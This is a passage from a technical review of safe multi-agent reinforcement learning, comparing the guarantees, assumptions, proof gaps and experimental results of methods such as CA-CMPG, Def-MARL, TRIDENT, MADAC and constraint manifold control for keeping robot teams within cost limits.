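So far, the agents know how the environment responds to their actions. If they have to learn this, the number of samples depends on how they can collect them. A generative model is a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and joint action the agents ask about. With one, Alatur and colleagues need at most about

n |S| H⁸ Σ|Aᵢ| / (ε³ζ²)

samples, where |S| is the number of states and Σ|Aᵢ| adds up the agents' numbers of actions. The formula leaves out constants, logarithms and a smaller term. Without a simulator, the agents must learn by acting, and they must not break the limit while they do so. The bound then becomes

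n |S|² H¹⁰ Σ|Aᵢ| / (ε⁵ζ′²)

Halving ε multiplies the first bound by 8 and the second by 32. Both bounds hold with high probability. They apply to only one constraint because the single-agent methods used to derive them handle only one.

For two agents on a grid of 16 cells, with four moves each, six-step episodes, and ε and the margins ζ and ζ′ all equal to 0.1, the formulas give about 7 × 10¹⁴ samples with a simulator and 6 × 10²⁰ without one. These are worst-case bounds, so a real run might need far fewer samples, but the formulas don't help in planning one.

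The sample bounds require a positive margin ζ, which is the slack that any single agent can secure whatever the others do. On the grid, an agent can secure slack by staying on the starting cell, where meetings don't count against the constraint. In the corridor, A cannot secure any if B keeps blocking the way. The bounds therefore exclude problems where one agent controls whether another can satisfy the constraint, although the version with a known environment can handle them when a feasible starting policy is available.

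### Why they did not use penalties

A Lagrange multiplier would turn the constrained potential game into an ordinary one, for which simpler methods exist. Alatur and colleagues give a one-step example in which this approach fails because independent agents cannot correlate their choices. Two agents share a reward, and each chooses between two actions. The reward is 3 if both choose the first, 4 if both choose the second, and 2 otherwise. Choosing the second action together incurs a cost of 1, and the expected cost may not exceed ½.

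Under the best independent policy, each agent chooses the second action with probability √½, or about 0.71, and the policy earns about 3.09. The penalized problem has a value of 3.5 at its best multiplier, λ = 1, so the duality gap is about 0.41. At that multiplier, one solution always chooses the first action, which is feasible but earns only 3. Another always chooses the second and has twice the permitted cost.

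Even without a gap, a penalty method may return a feasible policy that is not an equilibrium. If the agents earn 3 when they choose different actions, the best feasible reward and the value of the penalized problem are both 3.5. At λ = 1, every joint policy has the same penalized score. A solver could therefore return one in which each agent chooses its action by tossing a fair coin. That policy earns 3.25, and either agent could raise the reward to 3.5 by always choosing the second action.

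The grid experiment limited expected collisions to 0.1. CA-CMPG ended with one agent choosing, with probability 0.1, a route that collides with the other agent's, and a different route otherwise. Under one solution of the penalized problem, the agents collided every time.

A second experiment had eight agents in a congestion game with a safe and an unsafe state. The agents incurred a cost of 1 if more than half of them chose the same action at the first step in the unsafe state, and the limit on their expected cost was 0.5. The cost rose from 0 to about 0.5, and the agents stopped changing their policies. This is weaker evidence because, as the paper describes the game, it starts in the unsafe state only half the time, so every policy would meet the limit. Alatur and colleagues also note that such a game may not have a potential.

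### Learning at the same time

CA-CMPG requires agents to agree on turns and compare gains, which competing companies may not want to do. Jordan, Barakat and He removed both requirements in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*. Each agent observes the state, its own actions and rewards, and one shared cost, but not the other agents' actions or policies.

Their starting point is an ideal update of the whole joint policy. From the current policy πₜ, the next one maximizes

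Φ(π) − ‖π − πₜ‖² / 2η, subject to J_C(π) + ‖π − πₜ‖² / 2η + β ≤ c

In the objective, the squared distance between the policies discourages large moves, which is why the update is called proximal. In the constraint, it makes a policy count as more costly the further it is from πₜ. With a small enough η, these terms also turn a problem with many local optima into a convex one with a single solution. The extra slack β leaves room for errors.

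The agents solve this problem approximately by taking many small, simultaneous steps. Before each step, they check the measured cost. If it is within a tolerance of the limit, every agent moves its policy in the direction that raises its own reward. If the cost is too high, every agent moves in the direction that lowers it. Both kinds of step also pull the policy back towards πₜ, and the tolerance shrinks as the steps continue. Because all the agents see the same cost, they can switch together between raising reward and lowering cost without communicating.

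No one needs to know the potential Φ, because a small change in one agent's policy has the same effect on Φ as on that agent's return. When each robot follows the gradient of its own return, the joint policy follows the gradient of Φ. In the two-aisle chase, the robots' gradients would not combine into the gradient of any single function.

The theorem needs several conditions beyond the potential and the common cost:

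- The initial policy is strictly within the limit.
- From any strictly feasible policy, some policy satisfies the tightened constraint with at least a fixed margin to spare. Jordan, Barakat and He call this a uniform Slater condition. It excludes policies just inside the limit from which only a large change would lower the cost.
- The starting states are varied enough to cover every state that the agents might later visit.
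- All the agents run the same algorithm. At the end of each round, they also pick one of the recent joint policies at random, and the analysis requires everyone to pick the same one.

This last condition again requires the shared coin. The robots could meet it by loading the same list of random numbers, but the theorem would not cover a company that designed its own learner. Jordan, Barakat and He acknowledge that running the same algorithm may amount to implicit coordination.

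With exact gradients, at least one of the policies is a constrained ε-Nash equilibrium after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁴. With sampled episodes, the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁷ and the result holds in expectation. Halving ε therefore takes 128 times as many samples, compared with 32 times for CA-CMPG without a simulator. In both settings, the exponent is two higher than the best known at the time for the problem without constraints. The theorem does not identify which policy is the equilibrium, and the small steps between policies may break the limit.

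In one simulation, two, four or eight factories chose between clean and dirty production. Dirty production earned 4 instead of 2, but if any factory chose it, all of them paid a pollution tax of 4 in the next round. The constraint set a minimum on total output by giving each clean choice a cost of 1 and requiring the expected total cost to stay below 12. The factories settled on an equilibrium that approximately met this limit. In the other simulation, electricity producers decided how much to sell, and their expected total supply was limited to 16. They met this limit on average. Both tests show that the method can work on small problems, but these results are weaker than meeting the limits throughout training.

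### Keeping every update within the limit

Jordan and Kamgarpour later found a way for independent learners to stay feasible at every update, though only in one-shot games. Each player adds a logarithmic barrier to its own reward:

uᵢ(x) + η Σⱼ log(slack in constraint j)

The logarithm falls without limit as the slack approaches zero, so its gradient pushes players away from the boundary. The push is 10η times the constraint's gradient at a slack of 0.1 and 1,000η times at a slack of 0.001.

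A large step could still cross the boundary despite the push, so the players also cap their step size at the smallest slack divided by 2mL², where m is the number of players and L bounds how fast rewards and constraints can change. Dividing by m keeps the players from each using up the same slack. An update can then use at most half of the remaining slack, so the limit always holds. Every player observes the slack and can calculate the same step size without communicating.

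The players reach a constrained ε-Nash equilibrium within a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε³. This guarantee requires exact gradients, a strictly feasible start and a shared potential, and near the boundary there must always be a direction that increases the slack. In simulations of a two-player cooperative game and a five-player routing game with capacity limits on two links, every update stayed within the limits.

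The method applies to the one-step example with rewards of 3, 4 and 2, where Lagrange multipliers failed. It could still converge to both agents choosing the first action, which is also an equilibrium but earns 3 instead of 3.09. The proof requires an agent's return to be a concave function of its policy, which is generally not true in Markov games, so extending the guarantee to games with many steps is an open problem.

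### Opponents with a common budget

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) studies two such players who share a budget b. Their actions jointly determine the reward, but neither player can affect how the other moves, for example by blocking a corridor.

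This restriction makes Lagrange multipliers usable. Each player has its own convex set of occupation measures, and the constraint adds the two players' expected use. The algorithm adjusts one shared multiplier after each episode, so both players give up some reward when the total is too high, whoever caused the excess. Expecting opponents who compete for reward to cooperate on the limit is a demanding assumption. The algorithm also updates both players' policies in one calculation.

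The results concern totals over T episodes. Regret measures how much worse the two players did than an equilibrium chosen with hindsight. The violation is

max(0, Σₜ (expected use in episode t − b))

Both grow at most in proportion to √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, so their averages per episode shrink towards zero. If each player has 20 states and two actions and an episode lasts 10 steps, the formula limits the average excess to about 8 per episode after 10,000 episodes and 0.8 after a million, ignoring constants. The highest possible use in an episode is 20.

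Because the sum includes negative terms, episodes under the budget offset episodes over it. If the players exceed the budget by 1 in every odd episode and stay 1 below it in every even episode, their total violation is zero after any even number of episodes, even though they broke the limit in half of them. The 2021 theorem instead guaranteed that every iteration would meet the limits.

| Method | Whose rewards | Who coordinates | What the theorem promises | When it holds |
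|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired 2021 procedure | One shared reward | A trainer and agreed turns | Reward never falls and costs stay within their limits | Every iteration |
| CA-CMPG, known environment | Separate, with a potential | Agreed turns and a comparison of gains | Feasible policies and a constrained ε-Nash equilibrium | Feasible at every iteration, equilibrium at the end |
| Independent proximal updates | Separate, with a potential | No turns, but the same algorithm and random draws | A constrained ε-Nash equilibrium | At some iteration |
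| Logarithmic barrier, one-shot games | Separate, with a potential | No messages, but the same step-size rule | Feasible strategies and a constrained ε-Nash equilibrium | Feasible at every iteration, equilibrium at some iteration |
| Zero-sum method of Ding and colleagues | Opposed | One joint calculation with a shared multiplier | Average regret and net violation approach zero | Over many episodes |

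All five results assume that every learner follows the stated method. None of them covers the robot that starts leaving pallets in the corridor.

### Games without a potential

Most games with separate rewards are neither zero-sum nor potential games. One way to extend the results to them is to let a change in an agent's return differ from the change in the potential Φ by up to α, as Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) do in *Markov α-Potential Games*. They proved that every Markov game with finitely many states and actions fits this definition for some α, and that maximizing Φ gives an equilibrium in which no agent can gain more than α by changing only its own policy.

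Their results are for games without cost limits, but the effect on a method like CA-CMPG is easy to work out. If an agent gains more than ε/2, Φ rises by more than ε/2 − α, so progress is certain only if ε is at least 2α. In the two-aisle chase, α must be at least 1, which is as much as a robot can earn, so the guarantee is trivial. In a team whose rewards differ only slightly, α may be small enough for the guarantee to be useful. Some researchers have studied α-potentials with cost limits; *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) cites a work entitled *Learning Nash in constrained Markov games with an α-potential*.

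Another way is to accept a weaker kind of equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal guides the agents' play, and no agent would gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. The signal correlates the agents' actions, which independent policies cannot do. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) introduced an algorithm for games without cost limits. When all the agents use it, the distance between their play and such an equilibrium shrinks as log(T)/T over T rounds. For games with cost limits, Ziyi Chen, Shaocong Ma and Yi Zhou defined a correlated equilibrium in 2022 and proposed a Lagrangian method for finding it, according to Jordan, Barakat and He.

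Learners that do not coordinate may be unable to reach even the weaker goal in large games. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, proved that no polynomial-time method for independent learners can find accurate coarse correlated equilibria in all discounted games, assuming that some problems in PPAD, the class that includes computing Nash equilibria, take exponential time. They also gave an algorithm that works for every such game in less than exponential time. Adding cost limits cannot make the general problem easier, because it still includes games whose limits are too high to have any effect.

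## Constraints that must hold at every step (2024 to 2026)

The guarantees described so far limit expected total costs, so they permit collisions that are rare enough on average. Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, object that a single violation can be catastrophic, as in a car crash. They and several later groups worked on stricter guarantees, mostly for state-wise constraints, which must hold at every time step.

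A cost threshold of zero would also forbid every collision, but under the repaired version of the 2021 procedure, a team with zero cost could never change its policy. It would have no slack, and any change would add a positive penalty to its cost bound.

### States from which a team can stay safe

A state can satisfy a constraint even though a violation is already certain. Suppose a robot drives at 2 metres per second towards a parked robot and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 2 metres to stop. If it is 1 metre away, it has not hit the parked robot yet, but it can no longer avoid doing so.

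Li and Azizan exclude such states by looking for a controlled invariant set, a set of states that a policy can stay inside forever without a violation. Let h(s) be the safety margin in state s, such as the distance between two robots minus the smallest distance allowed. The safety value of a policy is

V_h(s) = min over t ≥ 0 of γₕᵗ⁺¹ h(sₜ)

where the states sₜ are those the policy visits from s, and γₕ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If the safety value is negative, the policy will break the constraint at some point. Otherwise it never will.

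The agents take turns raising this safety value. Each one picks the action that leads to the safest next state, given the new actions of the agents before it and the old actions of those after it. Ten robots with three actions each make 30 comparisons per state, whereas checking every joint action would take 59,049. Li and Azizan proved that the process converges to a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can raise the safety value on its own.

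The resulting safe set may be smaller than necessary. Suppose two robots carry a shelf towards a wall. They can avoid the wall if both turn left, but if only one turns, the shelf falls. If both start by driving straight, neither gains by turning alone, so the method classifies the state as unsafe.

Each agent keeps a second policy to earn reward on the task. Inside the known safe set, the agent takes the action with the highest return among those that let the team stay safe afterwards. Outside the set, it follows its safety policy. This dual policy iteration converges to a generalized Nash equilibrium, where no agent can raise the team's return by changing only its own policy while respecting the constraint.

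The safety check covers the whole team. If robot B would trap robot A by stopping, the next joint state has a negative safety value, so B is not allowed to stop. The method therefore avoids the error in Lemma 4.3, which left out B's direct effect on A. It also doesn't need a feasible starting policy, because the known safe set can start empty and never shrinks. The agents don't need a shared coin, because once each state has a fixed list of allowed joint actions, some deterministic joint policy is optimal, although the agents may not find it.

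The theorem assumes deterministic transitions, exact values and policies that depend on the full state. It also assumes that the agents know which state each joint action leads to.

### From the safe set to MADAC

When actions are continuous, agents cannot list all the safe ones. Li and Azizan's practical algorithm, MADAC (multi-agent dual actor-critic), therefore uses neural networks and returns to Lagrange multipliers, with the learned safety value as the constraint. The convergence theorem does not cover MADAC.

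The published formula also makes the multipliers hard to control. Discounting shrinks distant margins towards zero, so the exact safety value is never positive, and it is zero in every safe state, however far the robots are from danger. A multiplier falls only when the estimated safety value is positive, so with exact values it could rise but never fall. Other researchers include a term, (1 − γₕ)h(s), that would give a positive value to safe states with a positive margin. Li and Azizan left it out, but they note that their iteration scheme also works with formulas that include it.

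MADAC was tested on six tasks with simulated robots, using five seeds. The limits covered speed, posture and, for the Ant, contact with walls. MADAC earned more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian with equal or fewer violations, and MACPO failed to reach zero violations even on HalfCheetah, the easiest robot. But early in training, MADAC heavily violated the HalfCheetah limits because it learned to run fast before it learned to slow down. Part of its lead in reward probably comes from HASAC, the algorithm it builds on, which earned much more reward than HAPPO on the Ant tasks without limits.

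### Why a multiplier keeps growing

In *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) define safety as zero violations and explain why this makes Lagrangian training unstable. With a threshold of zero, the measured excess cost is never negative, so the multiplier λ rises after every violation and never falls. The penalty's effect on the policy grows with λ, making the updates larger and more erratic.

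MAPPO-Lagrangian largely avoids this because its official code gives λ a learning rate of only 10⁻⁷, so λ hardly moves from its starting value, which Zhang and colleagues take to be the 0.78 in the published settings. The low learning rate supports the suspicion that the algorithm applies an almost fixed penalty.

Their own method, Def-MARL, replaces the multiplier with a budget z for the task cost, which is the negative of the reward. Let T(π) be a policy's total task cost and W(π) its worst violation at any step, which is negative if the team always keeps a margin. The "epigraph form" of the problem is to find the smallest z for which

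min over π of max{ W(π), T(π) − z } ≤ 0

Suppose a hasty plan has a task cost of 10 and a worst violation of 0.5, while a careful plan has a task cost of 14 and a worst violation of −0.2. With a budget of z = 12, the hasty plan scores 0.5 and the careful one scores 2, so neither reaches the required score of 0 or below. With z = 14, the careful plan scores 0, so 14 is the smallest budget that works. Because z is subtracted rather than used as a multiplier, a large z does not make the updates larger.

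During training, the policy network takes z as an input and is trained on random budgets. After each step, that step's task cost is subtracted from the budget for the next one. A central trainer learns the task cost, while each agent learns to predict its own worst violation from its own observations.

### Choosing a budget without a trainer

After training, the agents have to find z on their own. Zhang and colleagues state in their Theorem 1 that each agent can find the smallest budget at which it is safe itself, and that the largest of these budgets is right for the team. The following example, which is not from the paper, shows that this can fail. Two robots can carry out a job in three ways:

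| Plan | Task cost | A's worst violation | B's worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| B takes a short cut | 10 | −1 | 5 |
| A takes a short cut | 12 | 3 | −1 |
| Both take a detour | 20 | −1 | −1 |

The trained policy picks robot B's short cut for budgets below 7, robot A's short cut between 7 and 17, and the detour above 17. Robot A is safe at the lowest budgets, and robot B becomes safe just above 7. At the larger of these two budgets, just above 7, robot A takes its short cut and breaks the constraint.

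The theorem assumes that no two budgets lead to the same task cost, which is impossible with only three plans. However, a continuous range of plans can satisfy this assumption over the budgets considered and still fail in the same way. The proof shows that the team's worst violation does not rise once the budget exceeds the correct one, but then applies this result to each agent separately. The agents could avoid the error by testing the same budget together and choosing the lowest at which all are safe.

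In most experiments, Zhang and colleagues let each agent use its own budget without consulting the others. On six navigation tasks, 97.9% to 99.0% of agents stayed safe with separate budgets, compared with 96.9% to 99.0% when they shared the largest budget, so the choice made little difference. Even a correct version of the theorem would require optimal policies and value functions. The method also does not account for noise or communication delays.

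### Def-MARL in simulation and on drones

Zhang and colleagues compared Def-MARL with MAPPO-Lagrangian on the six navigation tasks and two HalfCheetah tasks, using three seeds and 32 starting positions. They left out MACPO because in earlier tests it was similar to MAPPO-Lagrangian but much slower.

When λ started at 1, MAPPO-Lagrangian had low task costs but frequent violations. When λ started at 5, it was about as safe as Def-MARL but did much worse at the task. In a narrow corridor, three Def-MARL agents reached all three goals. With the weaker Lagrangian penalty, one agent was left behind, and with the stronger one, the agents ignored the goals. Def-MARL used the same main settings throughout.

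When Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate of λ so that it could adapt, training became unstable. They also tested a version of the Lagrangian method that used Def-MARL's measure, the worst violation, instead of a sum over time. On the task they tested, this version was unsafe at one learning rate and unstable at two higher ones, and λ kept rising. Def-MARL's advantage therefore does not come only from measuring violations differently.

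Its safety still fell short of the definition. If 98% of agents in teams of three stay safe, between 2% and 6% of runs contain a violation. Errors in the learned predictions seem to be the main cause, because adding a safety buffer helped a great deal. On a task where agents had to form a line, 93.4% stayed safe without the buffer and 100% with the largest one, while the average task cost rose from 0.102 to 0.127. A policy trained with eight agents kept 99.5% of agents safe in a team of 512, which leaves two or three unsafe agents in an average run.

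On real Crazyflie drones, the comparison was with model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead using a model of the drones' motion. No Lagrangian learner flew. Three drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals, from 16 starting positions:

| Method | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Def-MARL | 100% |
| Central planner | 0% |
| Central planner with a goal assigned to each drone | 87.5% |
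| Separate planners with assigned goals | 62.5% |

The Def-MARL drones learned to go through one at a time. Seven drones also succeeded in all nine of their runs. In another task, two drones had to keep a moving target in sight. Def-MARL had no unsafe runs and lost sight of the target for an average of 86 steps, compared with 206 for the central planner and 251 for the separate planners. These are good results for real hardware, but 16 successes in 16 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 17%, at 95% confidence.

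### A condition on every training update

*TRIDENT* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps MACPO's sequential updates and its limits on expected cost. It is meant to keep every policy used during training within those limits, which is a weaker requirement than safety at every time step. Its agents make both discrete and continuous choices, such as which server a drone should use and how fast it should fly.

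TRIDENT replaces Lagrange multipliers with a Lyapunov condition, which requires some measure of danger to keep falling until the system is safe. The measure L(s) is the expected cost from state s onwards plus a small allowance. For a threshold d and a rate α between 0 and 1, the condition is

E[L(s′)] − L(s) ≤ −α (L(s) − d)

where s′ is the next state. If L is 8, the threshold is 5 and α is 0.1, then L must fall by at least 0.3 on average at the next step.

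Each agent uses a linear version of this condition on its turn, together with a KL limit. This version limits the expected cost advantage of the joint action, so it includes B's effect on costs that A also counts. TRIDENT therefore does not depend on Lemma 4.3. The published formula does not show whether the earlier agents' actions come from their new policies. The accompanying text suggests they do, in which case the agents keep a running total, as in the repaired 2021 procedure. If the actions came from the old policies, each of ten agents could use the whole slack.

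When a cost is over its limit, the agents take a gradient step that lowers it. Meng and colleagues state that the total excess cost over K updates is then at most of order

√(K / (1 − γ)) / α

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 10,000 after 10,000 updates, ignoring constants. An average excess of 1 per update would satisfy it, so the theorem does not guarantee that every policy is feasible.

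The proof also has a gap. It assumes that each recovery step reduces the excess by at least a fraction α, apart from a small error, and cites the Lyapunov condition. But that condition compares successive states under one policy, whereas the assumption concerns successive policies. The recovery step also does not enforce the condition. In the earlier corridor example, if B stops with probability 0.5, A's expected cost is 0.45, 0.35 above its limit of 0.1. Under the assumption, one step should reduce this excess by about 0.035. With the published recovery rate of 0.0001, and a logistic function of one parameter as B's policy, one step lowers the cost by only 0.000005. The proof also has no term for the number of agents, although each agent's update can add to the cost.

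The experiments are more encouraging. Four simulated drones relayed data for 20 users under limits on energy and coverage. Meng and colleagues added up the violation percentages for the two limits and averaged over ten seeds:

| Method | Total violations |
|---|---|
| TRIDENT | 1.4 |
| MACPO | 5.9 |
| MADAC | 6.3 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 10.0 |
| TRIDENT with a Lagrangian in place of the Lyapunov condition | 8.3 |

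TRIDENT also uses known physical formulas to estimate reward. Without them, violations rose only to 1.8, so most of the safety improvement came from other parts of the method. In a simulated road intersection, TRIDENT had no collisions during training, compared with 2.1 for MACPO. This is surprising because nothing in the method prevents an untrained policy from colliding.

### A fixed controller under a learned planner

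*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) relies on a controller with no learned parts for safety. Every eight steps, a learned planner gives each robot a nearby target. The controller then moves the robot towards it while keeping a safe distance from its three nearest neighbours or obstacles.

The required distance is d₀ + v²/(2a), where d₀ is a fixed allowance and v²/(2a) is the room needed to brake from closing speed v with braking capacity a. At 2 metres per second and a braking capacity of 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 2 metres plus d₀.

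The controller adds a slack variable μ for each constraint and keeps it equal to the remaining margin. The states and slack values that satisfy these equations form a smooth surface, the constraint manifold. The controller makes three calculations:

1. It offsets changes in the margin that come from the robot's existing motion and the motion of its neighbours.
2. It removes any part of the planned movement that would leave the surface.
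3. It corrects small numerical errors by steering back towards the surface.

The slack can shrink only at a rate that itself approaches zero, so it never runs out. Guo and colleagues state that if every robot starts on its manifold and uses this controller, the whole team stays safe for all time. The theorem replaces MACPO's exact advantages with assumptions about the robots:

- The designer knows their equations of motion. Control inputs enter these equations linearly, and each robot's inputs affect only its own motion.
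- A safe set exists, and the motors can always produce the required control.
- No robot is at the limit of more constraints than it has control inputs. A robot on a flat floor has two, so being hemmed in by two robots and a wall already breaks this condition.
- Each robot observes its neighbours' positions and velocities.

The last assumption is too weak for the proof. Because the required distance depends on closing speed, the margin changes with both robots' accelerations. To offset B's motion exactly, A would have to know B's current acceleration, but B chooses that acceleration at the same moment, partly in response to A. A could allow for B's worst possible acceleration, but would then have to keep a greater distance.

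The braking margin also assumes that both robots brake, so the controller does not protect a robot from an outsider that keeps driving. Suppose robots A and B approach each other, each moving at 1 metre per second and able to brake at 1 metre per second squared. Together they need 1 metre to stop. If they are 1 metre apart and B, which belongs to another company, keeps driving, they collide, because B would cover the full metre in the time A needs to brake over half a metre.

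In tests on six simulated navigation tasks, between 98.6% and 99.9% of robots stayed safe. The remaining violations come from conditions the theorem does not cover, such as time steps of finite length, neighbours beyond the nearest three, crowding and inexact observations. Safety was high from the start of training, which was not true of MAPPO-Lagrangian or the other learned baselines. A planner trained with three robots also kept close to 100% of robots safe in teams of up to 21.

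When three robots had to cover three goals, the controller with a simple goal-seeking rule kept 97.6% of robots safe, but only 49.2% both stayed safe and reached their goals. The learned planner raised that share to 87.3%. Training took about 9.4 hours, compared with an estimated 136.8 hours with a controller that solves an optimization problem at every step.

### What each guarantee requires

| Method | Intended guarantee | What the designer must supply or assume |
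|---|---|---|
| Repaired 2021 procedure | Expected costs within their limits after every update | Exact advantages and a feasible starting policy |
| Dual policy iteration | No violations from any state in the known safe set | Known, deterministic transitions and the full state |
| Def-MARL | No violations at any step | Optimal policies and value functions, and a corrected way to choose the budget |
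| TRIDENT | A limited total excess cost over training | A strictly feasible policy, accurate cost estimates and a repaired proof |
| Constraint manifold control | No violations at any time | Known equations of motion, and neighbours that use the same controller and whose accelerations are known |

The fixed controller is easiest to justify for robots that only need to avoid each other, because engineers usually know how their robots move and can use that knowledge before any learning. It is less suitable for tasks that require contact, such as pushing a crate, where the motion also depends on the object. Def-MARL needs no equations of motion for training, so it could be tried on such tasks, but the robots would have to train in a simulator first because they would make mistakes while learning.

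## How often the limits are met in later experiments (2023 to 2026)

Since 2023, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian have served mostly as baselines for newer methods. These comparisons test both algorithms on many tasks that their designers did not choose, but the papers differ on what counts as meeting a limit.

### Four ways to count violations

Suppose a team trains for 1,000 iterations with a limit of 25 on its average cost per episode. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and each unsafe step costs 1. The average cost is 60 for the first 300 iterations and then falls to 20. Under the final policy, one episode in five has 100 unsafe steps and the others have none. Four quite different figures describe this run:

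| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Final average cost | 20, within the limit |
| Share of training iterations with an average cost above the limit | 30% |
| Share of unsafe episodes under the final policy | 20% |
| Share of unsafe steps under the final policy | 2% |

Theorem 4.4 concerns the expected cost after every update, so it can only be tested with the cost at each training iteration. Training can end with a low cost even after hundreds of earlier violations. The share of unsafe episodes does not test the theorem either, because a policy with 20 unsafe steps in every episode would meet the limit.

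Some papers call an episode unsafe if it contains any violation, others only if its total cost exceeds the limit. Under the first definition, it is hard to keep a long episode safe. If each step has an independent 0.2% chance of a violation, only about 37% of 500-step episodes will have none.

None of the experiments below checks the theorem at every iteration. That would require computing the team's exact reward and costs after each update and comparing the costs with the theoretical bound. This is possible in a small problem with known transitions, such as the 16-cell grid of Alatur and colleagues, but not for a walking robot.

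### Costs at training checkpoints

The nearest thing to such a check comes from Patel and Truong, who ran both algorithms on seven tasks from SafePO. SafePO is the library of algorithms that accompanies *Safety-Gymnasium*, and its standard cost limit is 25. One of its designers also worked on MACPO, which makes a careless implementation less likely. Patel and Truong trained each algorithm for 3 million steps with three seeds. They evaluated the policies at checkpoints during training and recorded both the final average cost and the highest at any checkpoint:

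| Task (limit 25, three seeds) | Agents | MACPO, final cost | MACPO, peak | MAPPO-Lagrangian, final cost | MAPPO-Lagrangian, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah Velocity | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.1 | 3 |
| Ant Velocity | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Ant Velocity | 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 4 |
| HalfCheetah Velocity | 6 | 25.3 | 27 | 2.2 | 4 |
| Ant MultiGoal, level 1 | 2 | 76.5 | 121 | 56.3 | 116 |
| Ant MultiGoal, level 2 | 2 | 59.4 | 122 | 76.3 | 127 |

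In the Velocity tasks, the agents share one robot's body and incur a cost when the robot runs too fast. An untrained robot is too slow to exceed the cost limit, so training starts from a feasible policy, as the theorem requires. With two or four agents, both algorithms kept the cost far below the limit of 25 at every checkpoint. With six agents, MACPO's cost went slightly over the limit and ended almost exactly at it.

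These results still provide little evidence about the theorem, because the evaluation measured a different quantity. Patel and Truong added up costs without discounting, while the algorithms trained with a discount factor of 0.96. If each unsafe step costs 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25, so every policy would satisfy a discounted limit of 25. The evaluations also used deterministic actions, but the theorem applies to the randomized policies that collect the training data.

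The published peaks are uncertain too. MACPO's peaks on the four Velocity tasks average 7.5 in the appendix but 79 in the main text, and 79 would be well over the limit.

The same results cast doubt on steady improvement in reward. On the two-agent Ant, MACPO's final return was 378, but its best return at a checkpoint within the limit was 493. MAPPO-Lagrangian's final return was 1,038, and its best was 1,315. Picking the best of many noisy evaluations exaggerates the decline, but both returns fell by more than a fifth, which is hard to reconcile with steady improvement.

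MACPO's costs were also low partly because the robots learned little. On the two-agent HalfCheetah, its reward was 657, compared with 1,882 for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 2,878 for HAPPO, which had no cost limit.

In the MultiGoal tasks, two four-legged robots have to reach goals while avoiding hazards. On levels 1 and 2, every evaluation episode exceeded the cost limit, whichever algorithm trained the robots. On level 1, HAPPO, which has no cost limit, ended with a cost of 47.4, lower than either constrained method, and a much higher return. MACPO's return was slightly negative. On level 0, all the algorithms had zero cost, including those without a limit, so that level is not a test of safety.

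### Messages about danger

Patel and Truong ran these comparisons to test their own method, Co2PO, in which agents warn each other of danger. Each agent predicts whether it will incur a cost within the next few steps. If the risk is high enough, the agent posts a message on a shared blackboard, summarizing its situation and stating what it intends to do and whether it will give way. The other agents read up to three messages from teammates in similar situations. In the corridor, robot B could post that it is about to stop, and robot A could wait outside.

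Co2PO met the limit by the end of training on all four Velocity tasks, with final costs between 9 and 15. Its costs peaked at between 126 and 154, five to six times the limit. The violations seem to have lasted beyond early training, because the appendix gives a "time to feasible" of 1.6 to 2.8 million steps out of 3 million. On one Ant task, the policy met the limit only in the last 6% of training. Patel and Truong nevertheless describe the violations as confined to early training and as a tradeoff for faster learning.

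The reported share of evaluation episodes that exceeded the limit on these tasks ranged from 29% to 45%. This share seems to cover the whole of training. Unconstrained MAPPO exceeded the limit in only 71% of episodes on the two-agent HalfCheetah, which would be strange for its final policy alone, since its final average cost was 667.

Predicting danger mattered more than the blackboard messages. When Patel and Truong stopped training the predictor on actual hazards, the final cost on the four-agent Ant rose from 11 to 28, above the limit, and the best return within the limit fell from 1,468 to 566. Removing the blackboard lowered that return only to 1,365, and the cost stayed within the limit. The method suits training in a simulator, where a crash harms nobody, but Patel and Truong acknowledge that the early violations may be unacceptable in some real systems.

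### Larger teams with local observations

*Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* reported that MACPO's results got worse as teams grew, and introduced an algorithm called SS-MARL. SS-MARL keeps MACPO's constrained updates but uses a graph neural network to combine each agent's observations with messages from its neighbours. The network's output has the same size for any number of agents, so a policy trained in a small team can also run in a large one.

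SS-MARL also extends MACPO's recovery step to agents with several costs. The step lowers a weighted sum of the costs that are over their limits, with weights proportional to the exponential of each excess. If two costs are over by 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Measured in units a tenth the size, the same excesses become 20 and 10, and the larger one gets almost all the weight. The choice of units could therefore change which violation the agent tries to correct.

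In the main test, three, six or nine agents had to reach separate goals without colliding with each other or with an equal number of obstacles. The limit was an expected cost of 1 per agent in an episode of 100 steps. SS-MARL's agents observed and communicated only within a radius of 1, while MACPO, in a version with memory, had access to global information. The published costs appear to be team totals, because the paper treats a cost of 7.00 for nine agents as compliant. Dividing them by the number of agents gives these averages over 100 test runs:

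| Agents | Limit per agent | SS-MARL | MACPO, one shared policy network | MACPO, separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.69 | 2.57 | 2.68 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.69 | 3.92 | 4.16 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.78 | 4.24 | 2.23 |

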